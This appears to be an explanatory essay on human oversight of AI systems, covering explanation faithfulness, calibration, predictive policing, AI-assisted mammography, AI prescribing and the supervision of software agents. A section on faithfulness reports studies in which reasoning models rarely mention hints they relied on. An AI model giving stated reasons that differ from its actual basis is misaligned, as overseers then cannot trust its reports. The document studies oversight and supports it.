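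Fluent explanations don't always increase reliance on wrong answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists received 20 difficult cases and advice from GPT-4, now an old model. Those who saw step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, similar to the 25% to 31% among those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The group that saw step-by-step reasons was also 7.2 percentage points more accurate.

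Part of that advantage arose because the AI was right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases) than when it didn't (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasons. But this comparison dropped cases where the advice could have mattered most, and a statistical model that controlled for the AI's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. So the reasons may have helped, but probably by less than the overall difference suggests.

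How much explanations help depends heavily on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with logic questions from the American law-school admission test. On the puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made people more confident. On the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's reasons scored 72.5%. The reasons also helped people correct more of the AI's mistakes (47.5%, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer).

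A likely explanation is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line but find it hard to match a paragraph about shapes to a picture. That supports Fok and Weld's theory but not all of their classification, because they had listed written reasons for logic questions as no help with verification. The logic experiment had only 20 people in each group. All of them worked with AI, so the experiment can't show whether people do better with AI than alone.

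Showing more of the AI's working can also make weak evidence look strong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had set it to be right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Seeing a disagreement didn't change people's decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but mainly by making people accept more advice, and didn't help them override the AI's errors. Agreement usually is some evidence in real systems, so it was reasonable for participants to consider it, but they couldn't tell how strong that evidence was.

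### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the system actually produced its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is B, and seeing whether the model switches to B. If it does, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models (language models trained to write out steps before answering) mentioned such hints in less than 20% of the cases where they relied on them.

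Another test is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, as Lanham and colleagues did in work that *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those steps. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also that models sometimes keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer.

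Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) add, in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, which a smaller model may have written. They worry that such text makes a system look like an expert who has thought the matter through, and they want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all.

That goes too far for answers that a person can verify. Anyone can check the factors 89 and 97 by multiplying them, however the AI found them. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. But unfaithful reasons are most dangerous when the operator has to interpret the result. The hotline caseworker can't verify her score, so she would use the reasons to work out what it is based on. If the screen attributes the 17 to the four earlier calls, she'll discount it, because she knows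 that they came from a relative in a custody dispute. If the score really came from the missed hospital appointments, she'll have dismissed a serious warning.

### Probabilities, and models that guess

A calibrated probability can show an operator which answers to review first, even though it doesn't explain them. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 60 with a probability of 95% and 40 with a probability of 55%. If it is well calibrated, about 3 of the 60 and 18 of the 40 will be wrong. An operator who reviews only the 40 will see about 18 of the 21 errors. If she knew only that the AI is right 79% of the time, she'd have no reason to start with one answer rather than another.

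People don't necessarily use probabilities well. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse when they saw middling ones. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw written reasons corrected 16.2%. With 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. On the logic questions, probabilities didn't improve accuracy.

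A simple rule using the same probabilities would have scored 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that people achieved. The rule accepts the AI's answer to a puzzle if the most likely option is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Cohen and colleagues worked this out afterwards from the same data, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles.

A language model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models decline on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

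This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly on the questions it doesn't get right, not the chance that a given answer is wrong. Suppose a model with a rate of 60% answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. It guesses wrongly on 120 of the other 200, so 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. If a model with a rate of 10% gets only 400 right, it guesses wrongly on 60 of the other 600, and again 13% of its answers are wrong. The second model guesses far less, so the operator usually finds out when it can't answer correctly, but the answers it does give are no more reliable.

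### Asking for the operator's view first

In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) describe two designs that change the order of work. A judgement-first design withholds the system's answer until the operator has recorded her own. An evidence-only design presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any.

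*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research finding that designs that make people deliberate can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but users rate them less favourably. Recording a view before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect people from its mistakes. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did this, but they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support the AI's mistake.

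Forming their own view first can also make people too slow to accept good advice. Cohen and colleagues' participants answered visual puzzles before seeing the answers of an AI they had been told was right about 76% of the time. Their final accuracy was still below 50%, and the more confident they had been, the less likely they were to switch. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all if they came afterwards. So asking operators to judge first probably suits work where they are often right and the AI's mistakes have serious consequences, and is less suitable where the AI is much more accurate than they are.

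*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes not showing the AI's answer to the person at all. Instead, a rule combines their independent judgements.

When a system shows only evidence, operators can end up doing the whole task by hand. In the pilot of Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, volunteers were asked whether claims were true and had no time limit. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and limited them to five minutes per claim. A list of options can also narrow an operator's thinking. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, some radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first was wrong, they adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, far more often than radiologists who saw a single diagnosis. The list was ranked, so it amounted to a recommendation, and an unranked list might do less harm.

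There are few good measurements of how much time these designs take. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people took longer with sources than with a bare answer, by about 11 seconds when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. Users may also prefer the display that helps them less. Kim's participants rated answers with reasons as better justified than answers with sources, although they caught the fewest mistakes when they saw reasons alone.

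### Transparency for other purposes

People may deserve an explanation even if it makes no decision more accurate. A patient whose doctor recommends surgery on an AI's advice might reasonably want to know why before consenting. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, point out that a hospital can test whether a system is accurate and fair without knowing how it works. Good test results don't by themselves answer concerns about consent, accountability or legitimacy, though philosophers dispute whether these require transparency. (The law also has requirements of its own.)

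Lim and colleagues argue that doctors can learn from a transparent system. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the doctor had deferred to an opaque system, this patient would have received the same treatment, but the doctor wouldn't have learned anything to use with the next one.

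The argument covers only explanations that closely match how the system works, and language models' stated reasons often don't. But the doctor in the example learns about the genetic risk by looking it up, so she could have learned the same thing after reading an unfaithful explanation. She needs a faithful one only if she wants to learn about the AI itself.

Engineers and auditors want to learn about the AI itself, and they can compare many explanations at once. A clinician may dismiss colour over the bones in one heatmap, but an engineer who sees it in heatmaps from hundreds of patients aged over 80 has found a fault to fix before hospitals use the model.

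## Who interprets: new jobs and the division of work

The caseworker on the child-protection hotline interprets every score herself. Her office could instead have one specialist interpret the scores for all its caseworkers, as hurricane forecasters interpret computer models for the officials who plan evacuations. Or it could let the AI system decide the clearest calls and give the rest to people.

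If every user interprets the results, the organisation can draw on what each knows about the case, but every user needs time and statistical skill. A specialist can learn the skill once and use it for hundreds of colleagues. Those colleagues then depend on advice they have no good way to judge, which makes the specialist's work a credence good too. Dividing the cases can save the most labour, but somebody has to know in advance which are safe to hand over.

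### The Dutch police's intelligence officers

In 2013, data scientists at the Dutch police finished the first version of the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). It divided the country into squares 125 metres wide and used population statistics and three years of crime records to estimate the chance of burglary and other common crimes in each square. Every week it produced maps for each four-hour block, with darker colours for higher risk. The data scientists built these maps for local police managers, who decide where patrols go. The managers never really looked at them and left that to intelligence officers.

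*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) follows one department of about 15 such officers in a large city from October 2016 to April 2019. Waardenburg observed their work for 565 hours, did some of it herself, and held 33 formal interviews with them and with managers, patrol officers and data scientists.

Before CAS, these officers had looked up records on request. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) quotes one who called the old job a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses". With CAS, they had to explain why a crime was likely and suggest what to do about it. The data scientists assumed that the officers could do this with access to police records and didn't need to know how the model worked.

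At first the officers only passed on the predictions. For each weekly overview, an officer clicked through 42 time blocks for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and typed every prediction into a document for fear of leaving out one that might come true. The managers found the lists too long, and the lists contained no explanation of why a crime might happen.

So the officers tried to find out why CAS had made each prediction, because the right response depended on the reason. One officer, Fred, explained that if CAS marked an area because many crimes had happened there, he could suggest a patrol, but if it did so because the residents had money, the police should warn them to protect their homes. The officers wanted to know which variables had produced each prediction, or at least the top three. The data scientists gave them a list of every variable in the model, but the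 officers couldn't tell from it which ones had mattered for any particular square.

The officers had more success with the police records. CAS often predicted that burglaries would happen in the morning, and they worked out a likely reason. Someone who leaves home at 8:00 and returns at 18:00 to find a window broken can only report that whole period, and CAS seemed to use the start of it as the time of the crime. The officers suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars weren't allowed, the lead developer answered that the place really was a parking area.

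The officers also asked patrol officers about the places on the map and learned that managers wanted as little as possible on paper. They cut their reports from an average of 28 time blocks to five, and from 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details such as outdated locks or possible suspects. Some of their choices had little to do with how likely a crime was. For example, two officers once picked two unfamiliar locations over two regular ones because they thought patrols would get bored of the same places.

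Eventually the officers stopped relying on CAS. The local IT desk built them an Excel tool that sorted police reports and estimated burglary times from the whole period in each report. They used this tool to form a view, then checked whether the CAS output matched it. Managers got a single slide with brief advice and no source. The head of the department told his staff to keep the choice of tools away from the managers, who just needed a clear recommendation. Waardenburg calls the officers messengers at first, then interpreters, and finally curators, because by then they were selecting what others would see.

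The officers became influential because nobody else could contradict them. The managers didn't want to deal with the system, and the data scientists worked in another building and met the officers about twice a year. The officers had the records and had learned what managers would act on. Management gave them about 20 minutes at the start of its regular meetings and usually sent patrols where they advised.

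Patrol officers came to trust CAS more. They had heard that it used many variables and assumed that experts had thought it through. They also saw only the finished advice, after intelligence officers had removed the predictions that looked absurd. The intelligence officers, who had seen those predictions, trusted CAS less than their own records.

The tidy slide also made human choices look like the algorithm's output. The data scientists had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. But at one briefing, a slide about a predicted nuisance problem showed a suspect whom an intelligence officer had found in the records and added by hand. Some patrol officers objected that he was a much tougher criminal than a nuisance problem would suggest. The commander overruled them, reasoning that the information came from the intelligence department, so there must be a reasonable link.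 If the officers had known that a colleague had picked the suspect, they could have asked her why.

Waardenburg attributes the officers' failure to understand CAS to the opacity of machine learning. This is only partly convincing, because CAS was a logistic regression, one of the easier kinds of model to interpret. Its score is a weighted sum, here of 47 variables, so a data scientist can calculate how much each variable raised the score of a given square and list the top three. The list wouldn't show what causes burglaries, and it could mislead where variables overlap, as income and house prices do, but it would have answered much of Fred's question. The obstacle seems to have been at least as much organisational, since the people who could have produced the list didn't think the officers needed it.

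It is unclear whether any of this reduced crime. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, the station won a national award, and its managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg notes that burglars may have switched to other crimes, such as cybercrime. She didn't measure whether the officers' choices were more accurate than the predictions they replaced.

### Dividing mammograms by risk

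European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial of a way to use fewer readings. In one group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

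The radiologists in the AI group could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they first read the images unmarked and then saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues withheld marks from the other 70% or so of mammograms because they might distract readers or cause false alarms. (The breast radiologists at Urbanside had learned to ignore a tool that marked too much.)

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score, expecting them to use it as a base rate, look harder when cancer was likely and raise fewer false alarms when it was unlikely. In their interim analysis of 80,000 women, the radiologists found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, one in 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one in 5,000 with a lower score.

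The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of cancers found between screenings come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
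| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here, because they include those the radiologists missed and tend to be more aggressive. The difference between 82 and 93 such cancers could easily be chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal. It is good evidence that the programme could cut readings by 44% without a large rise in missed cancers.

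The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

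MASAI tested the division of cases, the scores and the marks together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. It also involved only one AI system and 16 radiologists at one centre, most of them experienced.

In another design, used in ScreenTrustCAD and summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. A high score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design outperformed conventional reading. It keeps the human and AI judgements separate until the discussion, but it still requires a second reading.

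The designs also give radiologists different kinds of practice. ScreenTrustCAD's readers still saw the full mix of cases and judged them unaided. At 50 mammograms an hour, a radiologist in MASAI who read only those with scores of 1 to 7 would find a cancer about once in 100 hours, while one who read only those with a score of 10 would find one about every 17 minutes. A hospital that adopts MASAI's method should probably rotate its radiologists between the two lists, or some of them will hardly ever see a cancer.

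### Utah's prescriptions

Every woman in MASAI had at least one human reader, but most patients in a pilot that Utah began in October 2026 may eventually have no human reviewer. In the pilot, Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The pilot runs for a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

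Doctors supervise the AI less closely in each of three stages, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in a hundred, and the doctors recognise every mistake they see. The chance that they see none among the first 100 patients is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Among 500 patients it is 0.7%. The second stage therefore gives much better evidence about the system, although the patient may already have had the wrong treatment by the time the doctor reviews it. If the mistake affects one patient in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that 500 reviews will include no cases. This is a good reason to start with acne creams, where a rare mistake is unlikely to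 be disastrous.

Utah had already let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers then sample about 10% at random. Counting separately for each class makes sense, because a good record with one kind of drug may be weak evidence about another. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the plan. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

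A random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases. In MASAI's interim results, the second readings went to the 7% of women with the highest score, who had 85% of the cancers found at screening, whereas a random 7% would have had about 7% of them. The true concentration may be a little lower, since two readers find more cancers than one. But using the AI's score to choose cases for review doesn't catch the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. In earlier studies of the same software, only 45% of cancers that appeared between screenings had received the top score. A supervisor therefore needs extra review where the system indicates risk, plus a random sample of everything else.

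Doctors in the first stage practice judging the AI's proposals, which is different from examining a patient and choosing a treatment. After the 500th patient, this pilot gives them little practice at either.

### Supervising software agents

A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. It can produce more in an afternoon than its supervisor could read in a week. The most cautious arrangement requires the agent to ask permission before each action.

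Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions in an afternoon, one of which would do harm, and a supervisor spends 20 seconds deciding whether to approve each one. This takes more than two hours. Approval is the right decision 399 times, so the supervisor gains almost nothing from reading any one request carefully and will be tempted to approve at a glance. This temptation grows as the agent becomes more reliable.

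Approving actions one at a time also makes it easy to miss harm that builds up over several. An agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder and publish the folder an hour later. Both requests could look reasonable to someone who has approved 150 others in between.

Instead, the supervisor can let the agent work, follow its progress and intervene when something looks wrong. She can then focus more on whether the work is heading in the right direction. But like Bainbridge's plant operators, she has to notice and understand problems in a process she is no longer running. She also has to be able to undo the agent's actions, which is impossible once it has sent a payment or a confidential email.

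A sensible compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only before actions it can't reverse. If there are eight of these among the 400, the supervisor can spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. For the rest, backups and limits on which files the agent can open will protect her better than hundreds of hurried approvals.

The approval rate is a poor measure of how well this works. Someone who approves 99% of requests may be supervising an excellent agent, or may have stopped reading the requests. Her manager could find out with a *seeded case*, a case with a known answer placed among the real ones. Here it would be a request she ought to refuse.

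### What interpreters need from their organisation

An organisation that adopts AI to save time has to decide how much of that time to give back to the people who interpret the results. Nobody measured reading times in MASAI. At the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, each reading takes 72 seconds. There were 44% fewer readings, so each could have taken up to 129 seconds without increasing the total reading time. A hospital that keeps each reading at 72 seconds uses the whole saving to reduce workload, even though a radiologist reading alone no longer has a colleague to catch what she misses.

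Operators also need the authority to disagree with the system, even when its result is extreme. Lång and colleagues told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the interim results, the radiologists recalled only 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They evidently felt free to overrule the score, though these figures don't show whether they were right about the other 301. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a "mandatory" label. That rule may be reasonable if missing a child in danger is much worse than a needless visit, but it makes it harder for screeners to reject a score that is too high.

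Operators who are unsure about a case need someone to take it to. MASAI's radiologists could refer a mammogram to a meeting where two of them decided together. The proportion of cases referred didn't change, although the researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer many more. The intelligence officers could take their doubts about CAS only to the data scientists who had built it, and the data scientists dismissed those doubts. Complaints about a system should go to someone who has to investigate them and has no stake in the answer.

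Feedback on outcomes takes planning, especially where a decision changes the outcome. If police patrol a square where CAS predicted a burglary and none happens, either the patrol deterred the burglar or the prediction was wrong. The police could have learned more by sending no extra patrols to a random selection of the predicted squares and counting the burglaries there. This would be easier to defend for car break-ins than for violent crime. In screening, a hospital can link its mammograms to a cancer registry, as the MASAI researchers did, but it also has to send the missed cases back to the radiologists who read them.

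Finally, somebody has to track the tool's performance, because an update can change it without any visible sign. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography system. The older one gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. If only mammograms with the top score go to a second reader, such an update changes which women's mammograms are read twice. This update looks like an improvement, but one that made the scores worse would be just as hard for radiologists to notice. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, and her colleagues are keeping its mammograms so that they can test new versions on cases with known outcomes, and they write that any hospital using such a system needs to monitor it. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, and monitoring the software properly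 will take more work than installing it. Lång told Lund University that the bar for starting is rather low, since a region basically has to integrate the software into its existing IT systems.

Whoever monitors the tool should also monitor what people do with its results. At the Dutch police station, comparing each week's advice with that week's CAS predictions would have shown managers that the algorithm they were praising no longer determined where they sent patrols.

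## Who is responsible for the decision

Managers at the Dutch police station credited an algorithm with choices that intelligence officers had made. When a decision turns out badly, people often make the opposite mistake and blame the operator for what the system did, or for what the organisation did when installing it. If a radiologist passes a mammogram as normal and the woman has cancer, the radiologist made the last decision, but someone else may have decided to allow only 20 seconds for it.

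### When it is fair to blame an operator

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer needs *causal power* (she can change the outcome), *epistemic access* (she knows enough to see the risk and what would avert it), *self-control* (she can choose an action and carry it out) and *fitting intentions* (she wants to do the job properly). They argue that a person who meets the first three is morally responsible for the result. A racist who overrides an admissions system to keep out applicants of colour lacks only fitting intentions, so he is still fully to blame even though he is a bad overseer.

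An operator's power to change the outcome has to be real. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no power, and neither does a right to object if nobody acts on objections. She can also lose that power if the chance to override passes before she can react, and too little time can keep her from understanding what she is approving.

Interpreting differs from checking most in what the operator can know. A lawyer who cites an invented case could have looked it up, so it is easy to say what he did wrong. The caseworker on the child-protection hotline can't find out whether a score of 17 is right before she has to decide. It is fair to blame her for not reading the file, or for following the score because that was quicker, but not merely because the decision turned out badly. An operator who interprets results is therefore responsible mainly for how she reaches a decision, which is one reason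 to record her reasoning.

Taken literally, the conditions excuse too much. A doctor who never read a tool's instructions doesn't know its weaknesses, but that is her own fault. Responsibility therefore also depends on who could have supplied the missing knowledge, time or authority. The doctor is to blame if she skipped training that the hospital offered, but the hospital is to blame if it offered none.

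In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn these conditions into a checklist for organisations. The organisation checks whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, whether she can notice it and interpret it correctly, whether she has the authority and skill to intervene, and whether intervening is feasible given the effort and cost. They also divide oversight into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual results as they arrive, developers watch for a decline in performance over many cases, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts.

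These layers help to place blame, because people at each layer see different things. Someone with a year of results can see that the software misses far more cancers in dense breast tissue than in other tissue, but a radiologist who reads one mammogram at a time can't. Adding overseers can blur responsibility, though. When Gaube and colleagues tried their list on a hiring system, they found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the problem to the other.

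A rough test of an operator's responsibility for an error is whether another competent person would have made it under the same conditions. If most radiologists would have missed the cancer with the same images, software and 20 seconds, replacing this one would not have helped the patient, and the people who set those conditions bear more of the responsibility. The test fails if the whole profession has become careless, but it is better than judging by the outcome alone.

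People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those who had one. The experiment concerns how people feel, and people can be wrong about how much blame they deserve. Still, an employer who wants staff to take responsibility for AI results probably has to give them real choices.

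### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind the system.

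One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. A presidential commission called their actions the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, although it also blamed poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

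The operators misinterpreted a result because nobody had made clear to them what it measured. A caseworker could make the same mistake by reading a prediction about court decisions as a measure of present danger.

An organisation can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose an insurer has a claims handler approve 600 AI decisions in an eight-hour day. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can read only 48. Her signature on the other 552 is little evidence that those decisions were right. If one of them causes a scandal, the manager who set the quota, not the handler, had the knowledge and power to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for oversight without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

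But operators sometimes deserve the blame. An operator who had the time, information and authority to act but ignored a clear warning is at fault, even if the system was also badly designed. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes misplaced blame, so we can apply it only after working out who could have acted differently.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that many laws requiring human oversight make matters worse. In a 2022 paper, he reviewed 41 policy documents and found that they commonly restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, so the oversight gives little protection. But the promise of oversight makes it acceptable to adopt systems that would otherwise face much more resistance. Agencies and vendors can then blame the human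 overseer when something goes wrong.

The second step holds even if overseers catch some errors. Suppose an agency's staff make 8 errors in 1,000 decisions without AI, and an AI system would make 10. If overseers catch one of the ten, the agency can truthfully say that oversight reduces errors. But if it adopts the system because of that oversight, it goes from 8 errors to 9. The overseers would have to catch at least three, without adding any errors of their own, before the public was better off. (The system might still be worth having if it is much cheaper or faster.)

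Green would move the main decision to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that purpose at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject that justification.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed but are more hopeful. They point to studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and to designs that give people a more manageable task. In one such design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this restriction made the combined decisions more accurate. It also limits the person's responsibility, because they can't be blamed when the right answer isn't in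 the set.

Gaube and colleagues reply differently, treating the person at the screen as only one part of oversight. They want designated roles, time, monitoring of the whole system and evidence that harm has fallen, and they accept that human oversight can't deal with every risk. This is close to Green's position, but they disagree about what to do when nobody has shown that the overseers can do their job. Green would keep the system out of use. That seems right for a new system that could do serious harm, particularly if the agency can continue as before. It is less clearly right where the existing human decisions are also poor and untested. Allegheny County's call screeners often resisted wrong scores, which shows that oversight can work in a real office, but this is known only because a fault happened to test them.

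### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Blame also affects decisions that haven't been made yet. An operator who cares only about avoiding blame will follow the AI when

(chance it is right) × (blame for wrongly overriding it) > (chance it is wrong) × (blame for wrongly following it).

If an operator would be blamed equally for wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it, she follows it when it is more likely right than wrong. If wrongly overriding it brings one and a half times as much blame, she follows it whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being right. She will then sometimes follow the AI even when she has good reason to think her own view is better.

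In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential American jurors assign blame when a doctor accepts or rejects AI advice. Participants read about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

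| Treatment given | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

In both rows, the doctor gave the same treatment and caused the same harm, but the rating was 1.22 points lower when the AI had advised against that treatment. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. These figures suggest that rejecting unusual advice from an AI is no safer for doctors than following it, although legal scholars had worried that doctors who followed it would be sued. The table excludes about a third of those who finished the survey, because they failed questions that tested whether they had understood the case. The results held when Tobia and colleagues included them.

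A team led by Brown University researchers then ran a similar experiment on missed diagnoses. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about an AI system that had examined the same images. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient or family suing the radiologist.

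| What the mock jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly for the same mistake when the AI had found the problem the radiologist missed. It barely helped the radiologist if the AI had missed it too. The article calls the extra blame an "AI penalty". Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they learn that it doesn't.

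Disclosing the error rates clearly helped in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the differences were 6 or 7 points between groups of about 136 people, which could easily be due to chance.

Jurors also probably drew the wrong conclusion from the 50% figure. If half of the AI's positive results are wrong, the flag meant that this patient had an even chance of bleeding in the brain. That is a strong reason to look again, so the figure does little to excuse missing the bleed. The 1% figure is a better defence, because if a system that is very rarely wrong about healthy-looking scans also missed the bleed, it was probably hard to see.

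*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants, acting as jurors, read about a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged and a radiologist had missed. Among those told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient. Among those told that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. That is about the level in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so a second reading seems to remove the extra blame for missing something the AI found, but not to reduce blame any further. The jurors may have been judging how the radiologist reached the decision, which is sensible when someone has to interpret a result, or they may simply have given credit for more work.

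Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". As a result, patients undergo needless tests.

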